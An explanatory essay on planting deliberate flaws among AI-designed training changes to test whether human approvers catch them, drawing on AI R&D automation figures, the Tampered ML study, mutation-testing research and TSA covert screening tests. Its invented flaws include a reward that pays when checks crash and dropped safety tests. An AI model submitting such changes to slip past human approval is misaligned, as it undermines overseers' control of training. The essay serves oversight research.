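# Testing human approval of AI-designed training changes with planted flaws

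## What a human approval is supposed to guarantee, and how a planted flaw tests it

Under some proposed limits on AI self-improvement, a change to an AI system may go ahead if a designated person approves it. The person's signature proves that they agreed, but not that they would have noticed something wrong. A planted-flaw test checks whether they would. Testers write a proposal with a deliberate defect, mix it in with the real ones, and see whether the person stops it. Similar, older methods include covert tests at airport checkpoints and planted cases in radiology.

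One such limit appears in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), under which no AI system may copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers an AI system that builds a new system at least as capable as itself. The statement came from the second IDAIS meeting, which brought together AI scientists from China and the West in Beijing in March 2024. FAR.AI, a research organisation whose Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI, named the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

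The statement does not define approval or specify who gives it, what that person must have read, or how anyone would check. The scientists did put the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, for instance through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. An approval step used to enforce a red line should meet the same standard. Since nobody has a mathematical proof that a reviewer is paying attention, the evidence has to come from experiments.

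### How much an approver now has to cover

In early 2024 the Beijing rule was close to hypothetical. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, Claude's share of merged code (code accepted into the company's codebase) was a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By May 2026 it had passed 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

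These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company concedes that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Quantity is what matters for an approver, though, because somebody has to read the lines whether or not they are useful.

Newer figures are higher. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, Claude's share of code contributions was above 90% in September 2026. The filing also says that the daily volume of code per engineer, averaged over the three months to the end of September, was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The eight and the 45 should not be treated as one trend, since the company may not have measured them the same way. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en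 septiembre* (2026) adds that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the filing and admits that no outside party has verified several of its internal metrics.

If an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reading a day's worth of new code, the same hour would allow seven and a half minutes for that amount of code at eight times the volume, and 80 seconds at 45 times. Engineers who write less can read more, but even eight hours of reading a day would only restore the old pace at eight times the volume, and at 45 times it would allow under eleven minutes. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, an AI system that examines a proposed change before or alongside the human approver, takes some of the load by reading changes before they merge. Even so, Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Two easy responses are to let proposals wait longer or to have people read less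 of each one, and reading less leaves the record of approvals looking the same as before.

Most code is not a training change, meaning a change to the data, reward or settings that shape how a model learns, so Anthropic's figures on research are more relevant. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. At the "leads" level, the second highest, an AI system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area of this work where Claude operated fully autonomously. The company also acknowledged that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to rate AI work carries a risk, according to Business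 Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The 26% figure is directly relevant to the Beijing wording, which asks for both human approval and assistance. When a person gives a general instruction and then supervises, they provide little assistance, so human control depends mostly on their approval.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal work. It found that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. Most of that help still came from AI systems assisting human researchers. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced,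 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

None of these figures isolates AI-designed training changes, which an AI system has mainly conceived and written itself. Such changes may still be a small part of what approvers at Anthropic see. The figures all measure how much there is to oversee, but not how well anyone oversees it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) identify this gap in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They write that existing data consist mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not reveal whether oversight can keep pace with automated research, and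 they propose metrics to track whether it does.

### Three questions about one approval

To judge what an approval is worth, one can ask whether someone recorded it, whether the approver examined the change, and whether the approver would have stopped a bad one. People tend to confuse these questions, but each needs different evidence.

An approval log should record the approver's name, the time, and the exact version of the proposed change, so that nobody can swap in another version afterwards. Without this record, there is no one to hold responsible. But the entry is the same whether or not the approver reviewed the change carefully.

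An auditor can also look for evidence that the approver examined the proposal, such as how long they had it open, which files they read, what they asked, and whether they ran the code. Better still, the auditor can ask the approver to explain the change in their own words. Someone who can do that has read the proposal but may still have missed the defect. For example, a person can read every line of a filter for training data and correctly describe its purpose without noticing that one condition is reversed, so the filter keeps documents it should discard.

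Most proposals are sound, so approving them is the right decision, and an approver who never opened them would have made the same decision. Even a large number of ordinary approvals is therefore very little evidence of whether the approver would have stopped a bad proposal.

Testers can reasonably use past failures to evaluate a new reviewer, since they already know where the bugs are. Anthropic went back over the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai service and found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached production. The same method can't measure how well the original human reviewers did. Every bug in the sample had got past whatever human checks were in place, so the human catch rate is zero by construction, and the bugs that people did stop never became incidents, so the sample leaves them out. A second panel of experts could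 instead reread a selection of approved changes, which would turn up some of the missed flaws, but only those the panel itself is able to detect.

The only advantage of planting a flaw is that the testers know the right answer before the approver sees the proposal. They need this only to test whether the approver judges the proposal correctly. To find out whether staff open the files, an organisation can read the logs.

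### The test in five steps

In an invented example, an AI system proposes a change to how a model learns to write programs. Automatic checks run on each program the model writes, and the model's reward (the score that training pushes it to increase) depends on how many checks the program passes.

1. *Make the flaw.* The testers take a plausible proposal and put one defect in it. Here it might be a line that gives full reward whenever the checks crash, so that a model could learn to crash them instead of writing working programs. Before anyone else sees the proposal, the testers write down what is wrong and what an approver would have to point out to show that they had found it.

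2. *Plant it among real proposals.* It enters the approver's ordinary queue in the same format as the rest, with the same kind of description and the same apparent source. In a covert test the approver does not know which items are planted, though they may well know that such tests take place.

3. *Let the approver decide.* They have their usual time, tools and colleagues, and the testers give no hints. If approvers normally have ten minutes and a summary, then ten minutes and a summary is what the test should allow, because the aim is to measure approval as it really happens.

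4. *Withdraw it before it takes effect.* There has to be a hold between approval and the start of training, and the testers must control it. Otherwise a missed flaw would go into a real model and the test would cause the harm it was meant to measure. The testers also have to remove copies, since a colleague or another AI system may already have started to build on the approved change.

5. *Score the result.* The testers compare the decision, and the reasons for it, with the note they wrote at the start.

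A rejection counts as a catch only if the approver rejected the proposal because of the planted flaw. Suppose the approver in the example rejects the proposal because its description is unclear. The rejection only delays the flaw, because the AI system can rewrite the description and resubmit the proposal, perhaps within minutes, with the faulty line still in place.

### Scoring forty proposals

The *catch rate* is the share of planted flaws that the approver stops for the right reason. It is easy to game on its own, so a test also needs *clean controls*, which are proposals with no planted flaw. The *false rejection rate* is the share of clean controls that the approver rejects. The table gives invented results for three approvers who each see 20 planted flaws and 20 clean controls.

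| Approver | Flaws stopped for the right reason | Flaws rejected for another reason | Flaws approved | Clean controls rejected | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads with care | 14 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 70% | 15% |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The approver who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate if the testers count every rejection as a catch. Requiring the right reason makes this harder, but the approver could attach the same long list of possible defects to every proposal, and a long enough list will name the planted one. The clean controls expose this strategy, because the approver rejects all of those too. Testers can check for it by subtracting the false rejection rate from the catch rate. The careful reader scores 55 points on this measure. Both of the others score zero,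 as would someone who tossed a coin, because none of them treats flawed proposals differently from sound ones.

A "clean" control is one in which the testers planted no flaw. If it comes from real work, it may still contain a natural flaw, and an approver who rejects it for that flaw has done the job well. Someone therefore also has to read the reasons for these rejections before counting them as errors.

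The last quantity is *prevalence*, the share of items under review that are flawed. It is 50% in this test but presumably far lower in real work, where the same two rates would give different results. Suppose the careful reader reviews 1,000 real proposals, 10 of them flawed. At the rates in the table, they reject seven of the ten for the right reason, reject one for some other reason and approve two. They also reject about 150 of the 990 sound proposals. Fewer than one in twenty of their rejections is based on a real flaw, and the teams whose proposals are rejected will notice this.

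The approvals are even more misleading. About 840 of the careful reader's approvals are sound and two are not, so 99.8% of what they approve is sound. For the person who approves everything, the figure is 99%. Judged only by how their approvals turned out, the two would look almost the same, even though the careful reader stops most flaws and the other person stops none.

This calculation assumes that someone who catches 70% of flaws when half the proposals in the queue are flawed will also catch 70% when only one in a hundred is. Radiology researchers have used planted cases to test this assumption.

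## Making the flaws: what to plant in a proposed training change

A catch rate of 70% means little unless we know what the testers planted, because catching spelling mistakes shows far less about an approver than catching badly designed experiments. Before testers plant any flaws, they have to work out what can go wrong in a training change and where in the proposal an approver could see it.

### What the approver reads

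Software teams usually review a change as a *pull request*, which contains the proposed additions and deletions and the reason for them. Reviewers inspect the changed lines, check that tests cover them, and read the related bug report or feature request, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). For a training change, the approver would also want experimental results, and an AI system will often have written a summary of the whole proposal.

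Each of these parts can be wrong in its own way:

- The code can contain an error, or lack something it needs. Missing steps are hard to notice because the approver mostly sees the lines that changed.
- The stated reason can rest on a false assumption, for instance that two datasets do not overlap.
- The test results can be accurate figures from an experiment that does not support the conclusion.
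- The summary can leave out the detail that matters.

Testers should note where each flaw is visible, because an approver who reads only the summary cannot catch a flaw that is visible only in the code, however much they know. If approvers catch flaws in the stated reason but miss those in the code, they probably need more time with the code rather than training in experimental design.

The table gives five classes of flaw, with an invented example of each.

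| Class of flaw | Example | What happens if the approver misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test data | Some of the questions in the model's final test are also in its training data | The test score overstates what the model can do |
| Unfair comparison | The AI system tries 40 settings for its new training method and only one for the old method | The new method looks better because of the extra tuning |
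| Metric that does not match the claim | The claim is that the model makes fewer factual errors, but the test counts answers that include a citation | The team learns nothing about errors |
| Reward for the wrong thing | A model that writes summaries earns reward for every fact it includes, with no penalty for length | The model learns to copy out the source |
| Weakened safety practice | To save time, the team would run safety tests only on the finished model, not at intervals during training | A problem that appears early can go unnoticed for weeks |

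Leaked data, unfair comparisons and mismatched metrics make the evidence for a change unreliable. A bad reward or a weakened safety practice can do harm even when the evidence is good. The summary-writing model really would earn more reward, for example, and dropping the safety tests really would save time. Existing research on planted flaws is more useful for the first kind of flaw. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,858 planted flaws in machine learning experiments into eight categories, all of which concern whether an experiment supports its claim. None is specifically about rewards or safety practices, so an organisation that wants to test approval of changes to these will have to write many of its own flaws.

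### A filter that lets the test into the training data

Suppose a team trains a model to solve mathematics problems and sets 1,000 problems aside to test it. The training data comes from the web, where many of the same problems appear, so the team's filter deletes any page that shares a run of 13 words with a test problem. This filter is slow, and an AI system proposes a replacement that computes a short fingerprint of each page, compares it with the fingerprints of the 1,000 problems, and deletes the page if it finds a match.

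Two fingerprints match only if the texts are identical. The new filter deletes a page that contains only one test problem, but it keeps a page that also has the solution and a reader's comment, so the model trains on the problem and its answer.

The approver sees a short code change with no programming errors. The stated reason for the change is true: the old filter takes nine hours and the new one takes twenty minutes. The automatic tests pass, including one that checks that the filter deletes an exact copy of a test problem. A model trained on the newly filtered data scores 71% on the 1,000 problems, up from 62%. According to the AI-written summary, the change removes test problems faster and raises accuracy by nine points.

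Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 test problems leaked into the training data. The model solves 276 of those (92%) because it has seen the answers. It solves 434 of the other 700 (62%), the same rate as before. Its overall score rises from 62% to 71% (710 problems) entirely because of the leak, and the model is no better at mathematics.

Before planting this flaw, the testers write down what counts as catching it. When Ebadian and colleagues checked whether AI models had picked the sound experiment for the right reason, they required the model's reasoning to identify the part of the design that differed, what was wrong with it, and why that spoiled the result. Here the approver would have to say that the filter matches only whole pages, so pages that contain a test problem among other text stay in the training data and inflate the score. A general request to double-check the data would not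 count.

An approver might also write that a nine-point jump looks like leakage, and hold the change until someone investigates. This should probably count as a catch, because the approver has identified the right problem and any competent investigation would then find the faulty rule. The testers need to decide this before the test, because afterwards they will know whose score depends on the decision.

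The testers also need to show that the flaw exists. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, used 30 pull requests, 25 with planted defects and 5 without. Each defect had a scoring rule, set before the pull request was opened, that had to detect the defect in the changed code but not in the original. For the filter, the testers can run both versions and count the test problems that remain in the training data. If the old filter leaves none and the new one leaves 300, nobody can reasonably dispute that the change introduced a leak.

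### How *Tampered ML* made 1,858 flaws

Most flaws in an experiment are harder to prove than that one. *Tampered ML*, by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Toronto and Anthropic, describes an attempt to produce such flaws in bulk. The researchers took 981 papers that leading machine learning conferences had selected for special presentation. For each experiment they used, an AI model wrote a proposal from the details in the paper. The model then planned one flaw and edited the proposal to include it, so that each experiment had an original proposal and a tampered one.

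The edits are small. The median proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2.0% of the text, or roughly 21 words. Every edit changes less than 10% of the text.

AI models then checked each pair, and the researchers discarded a candidate if one repair or retry did not fix it. To pass, a pair had to meet these conditions:

- The original proposal matches the experiment in the paper and makes sense without it.
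- The edit departs from what the paper's authors did, and does not happen to match another version of their experiment.
- The edit changes the experiment itself, so that no single way of running it would fit both proposals.
- A reader can detect the flaw from the proposal and its research context, without looking up the paper.
- Nothing in the wording gives away which proposal is the tampered one.

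Anyone who plants flaws for human approvers needs similar checks, and the fourth is easy to neglect. If the proposal for the new filter did not show the matching rule, an approver could miss the flaw without doing anything wrong.

The researchers then removed pairs that a panel of AI models found easy, so the remaining 1,858 are harder than the process normally produces. They showed each pair to a model twice, once in each order, and asked which design was sounder. A model scored only if it chose the original both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The best models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5, were right on about 78–79% of pairs. Fable 5 declined to answer on 7.8% of pairs, and its headline score uses Opus 5's answers for those. It scored 73.5% when refusals were counted as errors.

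The order of presentation strongly affected some models' choices. Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single presentations but was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

An approver normally gets one proposal, without a sound version to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues came closer to this situation by having models rate each proposal separately from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as correct if the original got the higher average rating. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when it saw the two side by side. Opus 5 was again the best, at 68.8%, where guessing would give 50%. This test is still easier than an approver's task, which requires a yes or no on each proposal. A model could rate both proposals as sound and still be correct if the original came out one point ahead.

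Models that chose the tampered design had often noticed the problem and then excused it. One model acknowledged that the tampered design leaked some information about the right answers, but preferred it because it disclosed the leak, while the other design didn't specify the procedure. Human approvers can do the same. An approver who never saw the flaw needs different help from one who saw it and let it pass, and testers can't tell the two apart if they record only the decision.

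On a harder subset of 896 pairs, two models did better when told that one design contained a deliberate flaw, and better still when told the flaw's category. An approver who knows that a particular proposal is a test would have the same advantage.

### When an expert defends the flaw

The researchers also recruited 92 validators with graduate-level training in machine learning to check whether the flaws were real. The validators saw both designs side by side with the differences highlighted, and they knew that one had been tampered with. The pairs they saw included a disproportionate number that strong models had got wrong. Real approvers don't work under these conditions, so the study did not measure how well people find flaws unaided.

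Each validator first chose the sounder design or marked the comparison as unclear. The researchers then revealed the flaw and asked whether it was valid (real and consequential), ambiguous or invalid. Of 210 pairs, the validators judged 166 valid, 27 ambiguous and 17 invalid. After correcting for the excess of hard pairs, the researchers estimated that 86% of the full set is valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). By that estimate, experts would judge about one in seven of the planted flaws ambiguous or invalid, even though all of them had passed the automatic checks.

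Some validators thought the change was too small to matter, doubted its supposed effect, or lacked a detail they needed to judge it. In most disputed cases, though, the validator agreed that the method had changed but saw a trade-off or a reasonable alternative rather than a clearly worse method. One wrote, "I think both are valid choices, and probably both should be reported".

The hardest problem in making flaws for a planted-flaw test is that when the tester and the approver disagree, either of them may be wrong. Before the reveal, validators chose the tampered design in 73 cases. Afterwards, they accepted that the flaw was valid in 46 of these, so their original choice was a mistake, but they still had doubts in the other 27. Their choices alone would not have separated the mistakes from the objections. Some validators may also have accepted a flaw only because the researchers had just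 explained it to them, in which case the 86% figure is too high.

Disputed flaws can change a catch rate considerably. The careful reader in the earlier example stopped 14 of 20 planted flaws, or 70%. If three of the six they approved were defensible choices, they stopped 14 of 17 real flaws, or 82%.

A harder test can make this problem worse. Validators judged only 66% of the pairs valid when three strong models had all failed on them, compared with 93% when at least two had succeeded. So testers who keep the flaws that everybody misses will collect many that are not really flaws.

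One solution is to plant only flaws that someone can verify. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, includes only defects that cause system faults and excludes stylistic preferences as subjective. The leaking filter would qualify. Running safety tests only at the end of training might not, since one expert could call it reckless and another a sensible saving. A written rule would settle that disagreement. Eight of the pull requests in *Fixed or Deleted?* break a project's own convention about what each part of the code may do, and a laboratory could use its own safety rules in the same way. If the rules require safety tests at fixed intervals, a proposal that drops those tests without permission is wrong whether or not the approver likes the rule.

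Testers can also ask several experts to judge each flaw before planting it, and drop any that the experts disagree on. *Tampered ML* had only one validator per pair. But many real training changes involve trade-offs, so a test with no disputable changes would leave out much of an approver's job. Testers could plant some disputable changes, exclude them from the catch rate, and read what the approvers wrote about them.

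### Whether artificial flaws are as hard to find as natural ones

A planted flaw may differ from natural ones even if every expert accepts it as a flaw. The catch rate covers only planted flaws, so using it to estimate how many natural flaws get through assumes that both kinds are about equally hard to find. Software engineers have studied a version of this problem with *mutants*, copies of a program in which a tool has made one small change, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. They judge a test suite, a collection of automatic tests, by how many mutants it detects.

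In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared mutants with other faults in eight programs. For each program, they drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each. One program, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults found during testing and use. The median suite for Space detected 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults, so the mutants were a good substitute for real faults.

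The other seven programs were much smaller and had faults that experienced engineers had written by hand. In these programs, the suites detected mutants an average of 22 percentage points more often than the handmade faults. Part of the reason is that the engineers had thrown out about 38% of their original set as too easy to detect, and a further 18% as too hard. Andrews and colleagues concluded that handmade faults make tests look worse than they are. But their evidence on real faults comes from a single program.

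A later study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014), used many more real faults, 357 from five Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants. For each real fault, the researchers took a test suite that missed it and added a test that exposed it. If mutants resemble real faults, the stronger suite should also detect more mutants, and for 73% of the faults it did. For 17% of the faults, they found no obvious kind of small automatic change that would produce a matching mutant.

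Larger test suites detect more mutants and more real faults, which complicates comparisons between the two. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a finding by Papadakis and colleagues that the link between detecting mutants and detecting real faults became weak once they accounted for suite size. The same paper calls the share of mutants detected "a proxy, and a contested one". However, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues found evidence in favor of mutants in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021). Their data, almost 15 million mutants and past fixes of serious faults, suggested that mutants would have exposed gaps in the tests when developers introduced those faults.

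All of this concerns automatic tests, which run the code, while an approver mostly reads it. A reversed comparison sign may escape every test and be obvious to a reader, or the other way round. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* compares four fault-making tools and reports that a planted fault whose text resembles a real fault does not necessarily behave like it. Mutants that work well for judging tests could therefore be poor for judging approvers.

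The closest evidence on reviewers comes from AI models rather than people. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewed computer chip designs that contained either a mutant or a bug that an AI model had made while writing the design. On the same designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 AI-written bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). They wrongly rejected correct designs about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%). The reviewers may have missed more AI-written bugs because a mutant changes one visible symbol, while an AI-written bug sits inside code that a model generated to look right.

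The pattern may not hold for human readers, or for training changes as opposed to chip designs. But the natural flaws in an AI-designed training change would also be written by AI. If the pattern does hold, an organisation that plants only mutants will overestimate how well its approvers catch natural flaws.

### Writing flaws, generating them or reusing old ones

Testers can write flaws by hand, have an AI model generate them, or reuse flaws from real changes that a team later had to reverse.

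An expert who writes a flaw by hand can fit it to the organisation's own code and rules, and can explain exactly what is wrong. But this is slow, and handmade flaws can be easier or harder to detect than real ones. *BugGen* (2025), on chip design, notes that engineers tend to put bugs in the parts they know best, where existing checks already cluster. In the study by Andrews and colleagues, however, handmade faults were harder to detect than real ones. Another team also cannot easily reproduce a set of flaws that depends on one engineer's idea of a realistic mistake.

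AI models can produce flaws in large numbers, but the quality varies. *BuggyMLE* (2026) contains AI-generated bugs in machine learning code, rated from 1 to 5 for realism. The lowest-rated bugs are open sabotage with invented justifications in the comments, and would test very little. The highest-rated resemble honest mistakes, such as using a list of sorted positions where the code needs each item's rank. Some bugs lower the final test score without changing the validation score, which developers watch as they work.

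AI models also produce more unusable flaws than rule-based tools do, and someone has to remove them before a test. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) reports that mutants from AI models had a detection rate of 76.47% on 851 real bugs, against 44.15% for rule-based ones. But the AI-made mutants more often failed to compile, duplicated one another, or left the program's behavior unchanged.

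Generated flaws, when made well, are hard to recognise as artificial. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven people with Python experience labelled bugs as real or synthetic and were right 55.17% of the time, barely better than guessing. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) compares 100 generated bugs with 100 natural ones and finds no evidence that experienced programmers can reliably tell them apart. *WitnessGym* (2026) also reports a close resemblance, using AI judges and 700 bugs of each kind.

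A set of planted flaws can be unrealistic even if each flaw is convincing. For example, they might all be data leaks when most real mistakes are unfair comparisons. *RXSynth* (2026) makes the same point about synthetic bugs for training: a genuine defect is a poor example if the set differs too much from the real population. In *Tampered ML*, 20.5% of the flaws are confounded comparisons, where something else changes along with the thing under test, and only 2.8% are data leaks. Those shares reflect what the AI model generated and which flaws passed the checks, and nobody knows the shares in real proposals.

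Reused flaws are realistic because people actually made them, but it is hard to collect enough. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes and ended with 357 usable faults, after discarding those they could not compile, reproduce or separate from unrelated edits. A laboratory has far fewer reversed training changes than a large software project has bug fixes, and its approvers may remember them.

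Changes that a team reversed after approval are a skewed sample too, because an approver had already missed the flaw once. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. It traces known bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them and gives those requests to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged, but 64.2% of those found only afterwards. Testers who use only reversed changes would underestimate the catch rate for flaws in general, though their figure may be right for flaws that get past a first reader.

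The sources can also be combined. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on real fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn correct code into faulty code, and reports more realistic bugs than methods that ask a model to insert one. *BugPilot* (2025) has an AI system add features to existing code and keeps the results that accidentally break a test. These accidental bugs were harder for AI models to repair than bugs an AI system inserted on purpose, which were less varied and usually much simpler than real bugs.

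The accidental method suits AI-designed training changes especially well. An organisation could have its AI system write proposals in the usual way, ask a panel of experts to review them slowly, and plant the mistakes the panel finds. Approvers would then face errors that this system makes. The panel will find only the mistakes it can recognise, so the organisation should add flaws from other sources and report a separate catch rate for each source.

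## Planting flaws in live work: covert tests at airports

Once testers have a set of flaws, they have to plant them in people's real work. Airports have done this for years. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for screening at about 440 airports, tests its screeners in two ways. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images, and undercover testers try to carry mock weapons through checkpoints. The government keeps most detection rates secret, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published two detailed reports on how the tests work and where they go wrong.

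### Pictures of weapons in real bags

In *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The operator should spot it and call for a search. The software records the response and tells the operator that the picture was a test. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), TSA uses projection to measure how well operators identify prohibited items, and to keep them alert and practiced at spotting things they seldom see, since people tend to miss what is rare. Managers at each airport check the results every month, and operators who miss too many pictures need extra training.

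Projection tests whether one screener can spot a threat in an X-ray image. It doesn't test whether a colleague would search the bag properly, or whether a passenger could carry the same gun through under a coat. It doesn't test the X-ray machine either, because the software supplies the picture of the weapon whether or not the machine would have produced a clear one. But it is easy enough to repeat all day, and it involves no physical bomb that could be lost.

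A similar test of training changes would alter only what the approver sees. Suppose an AI system proposes a sound new filter for training data. The review page could show a version with one condition reversed, while the stored code stayed correct. If the approver missed the flaw, the faulty version still could not run. The software would then identify the planted line and ask for a fresh decision on the real version, because the approver had agreed only to the altered one.

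This works only for approvers who judge by reading. Someone who runs the stored code will find nothing wrong with it and may notice that it differs from what is on the page.

TSA had trouble keeping projection running and collecting its results. Between fiscal years 2009 and 2012, it installed new X-ray machines at some airports but turned projection off on them for an extended period because of software problems. Many older machines could not upload their results automatically, and some airports didn't submit them manually. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no projection data. A few of these were seasonal airports or had lost their commercial flights, but TSA could not say how many, and it had no procedure for noticing missing data. GAO judged the data too incomplete to describe national trends. Its follow-up page now lists its recommendation on complete data as implemented.

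A laboratory could easily make the same mistake when it replaces its review software. If planted flaws stop reaching approvers after the change, nobody can miss any, and the monthly count of misses drops to zero. Testers should record how many planted flaws each approver saw and treat a month without any as missing data.

TSA also adjusted its library of pictures. It might replace a picture that nearly everybody caught with a harder one, and recheck a picture that people often missed in case it was unrealistically difficult. This is sensible for training, but it makes detection rates hard to compare from year to year, because harder pictures can lower the rate even when the operators are just as good. Testers who want to follow approvers over several years should keep the difficulty steady, or at least report results for old and new flaws separately.

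Operators may also get better at recognising the pictures in the library without getting better at recognising weapons. In 2016 TSA still planned to spend the next year finding out whether performance had improved and what had contributed to it.

### People with mock weapons

In a covert checkpoint test, a tester poses as a passenger and tries to get a gun or an imitation bomb past security, on their body or in a bag. They go through everything a passenger would: the document check, the metal detector or body scanner, the X-ray of their belongings, and any search that follows. This tests the whole procedure, including how well staff and machines work together.

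GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes two TSA offices that ran covert tests. Security Operations tested whether screeners followed the existing procedures. Inspection also tested the procedures and the equipment, so a mock bomb that got through could be a sign of a bad procedure or a weak scanner, even if every screener had followed the procedures.

For a training change, the equivalent is a flawed proposal that goes through the entire approval process, including automatic tests and any automated reviewer. If the automated reviewer stops the proposal, the organisation learns that its process can catch this flaw, but not whether the human approver would have caught it. To measure the approver, testers have to let some flaws past the earlier checks and report the approver's results separately from those for the whole process.

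Even when testers know that a screener missed something, they may not know why. Security Operations asked its testers to attribute each failure to one of three causes: the screener didn't know what to do, did it badly, or didn't treat it as important. GAO's auditors watched numerous failures, and testers attributed most of them to the same cause. All the testers who did so told GAO they had chosen it by default after ruling out the other two. An organisation that classifies approvers' mistakes this way could easily give approvers the wrong training. It would learn more by asking each approver, soon after the test, which parts of the proposal they had read and whether they had noticed the planted line.

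### What the leaked failure rates show

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover agents had got fake weapons past TSA in 67 of 70 tests, a failure rate of 96%. Inserra (2015) repeated the figure in *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security* and noted that the inspector general's report behind it was not public. The inspector general is the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department.

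The result is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing the test design. The 70 tests might have been a fair sample of ways to smuggle a weapon, or mostly repeats of a few very good tricks. Screeners who miss 67 ordinary attempts are much worse at their job than screeners who miss 67 by experts who know the scanner's weak points.

That September, the inspector general reported on tests at eight airports and blamed technology, TSA's procedures and human error, according to The Washington Times (2015). It is unclear whether these were the leaked tests. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) told Congress that the results are classified as Secret. The inspector general also said that TSA was not surprised, because its own covert tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. The similar results make a fluke less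 likely, though TSA's tests are also secret.

The inspector general's next round of tests covered 20 airports of different sizes, according to later testimony from the DHS Office of Inspector General (2019). The failure rate is often given as 80%, but the evidence for that figure is weak. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cited an unnamed source who said that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. The 80% figure came from a question by ABC News, to which the source answered, "You are in the ballpark." Fortune (2017) left out the question and reported a failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%.

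Screeners failed 96% of the covert tests in 2015 and 80% in 2017. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the two rounds were equally hard, so we can't conclude that screening improved.

In July 2025, DHS began to let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. The inspector general then found in covert tests that TSA's scanners can't effectively screen shoes, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). This round of tests has produced no public failure rate.

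This finding is arguably more useful than a failure rate because TSA can use it to decide what to fix. More training would not help a screener whose scanner cannot show what is in a shoe. Approvers can have the same problem. If their review page hides files above a certain size, they will miss every flaw in those files, and the remedy is to change the page.

### Tests that the screeners can recognise

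In fiscal year 2015, TSA hired a contractor to run the same kind of covert tests at 40 airports where local staff had already run them. GAO reported in 2016 that screeners did worse on the contractor's tests and that the local results had therefore probably overstated their performance. TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said they had difficulty finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't know. The gap between the contractor's results and the local ones shrank over a further six months of testing, which TSA attributed to better communication with the airports about the findings.

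TSA then set up a headquarters team to repeat some of the local tests. GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In each of three six-month periods, the headquarters team recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than the local teams did, and the difference was larger than TSA's standard allowed. For checked baggage, the difference was within the standard. The exact rates are classified.

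GAO's auditors found two ways screeners might recognize a local test. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, as he usually did. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew a test was under way because the local team always hid its weapons in the same bag. Screeners passed every local test that the auditors watched.

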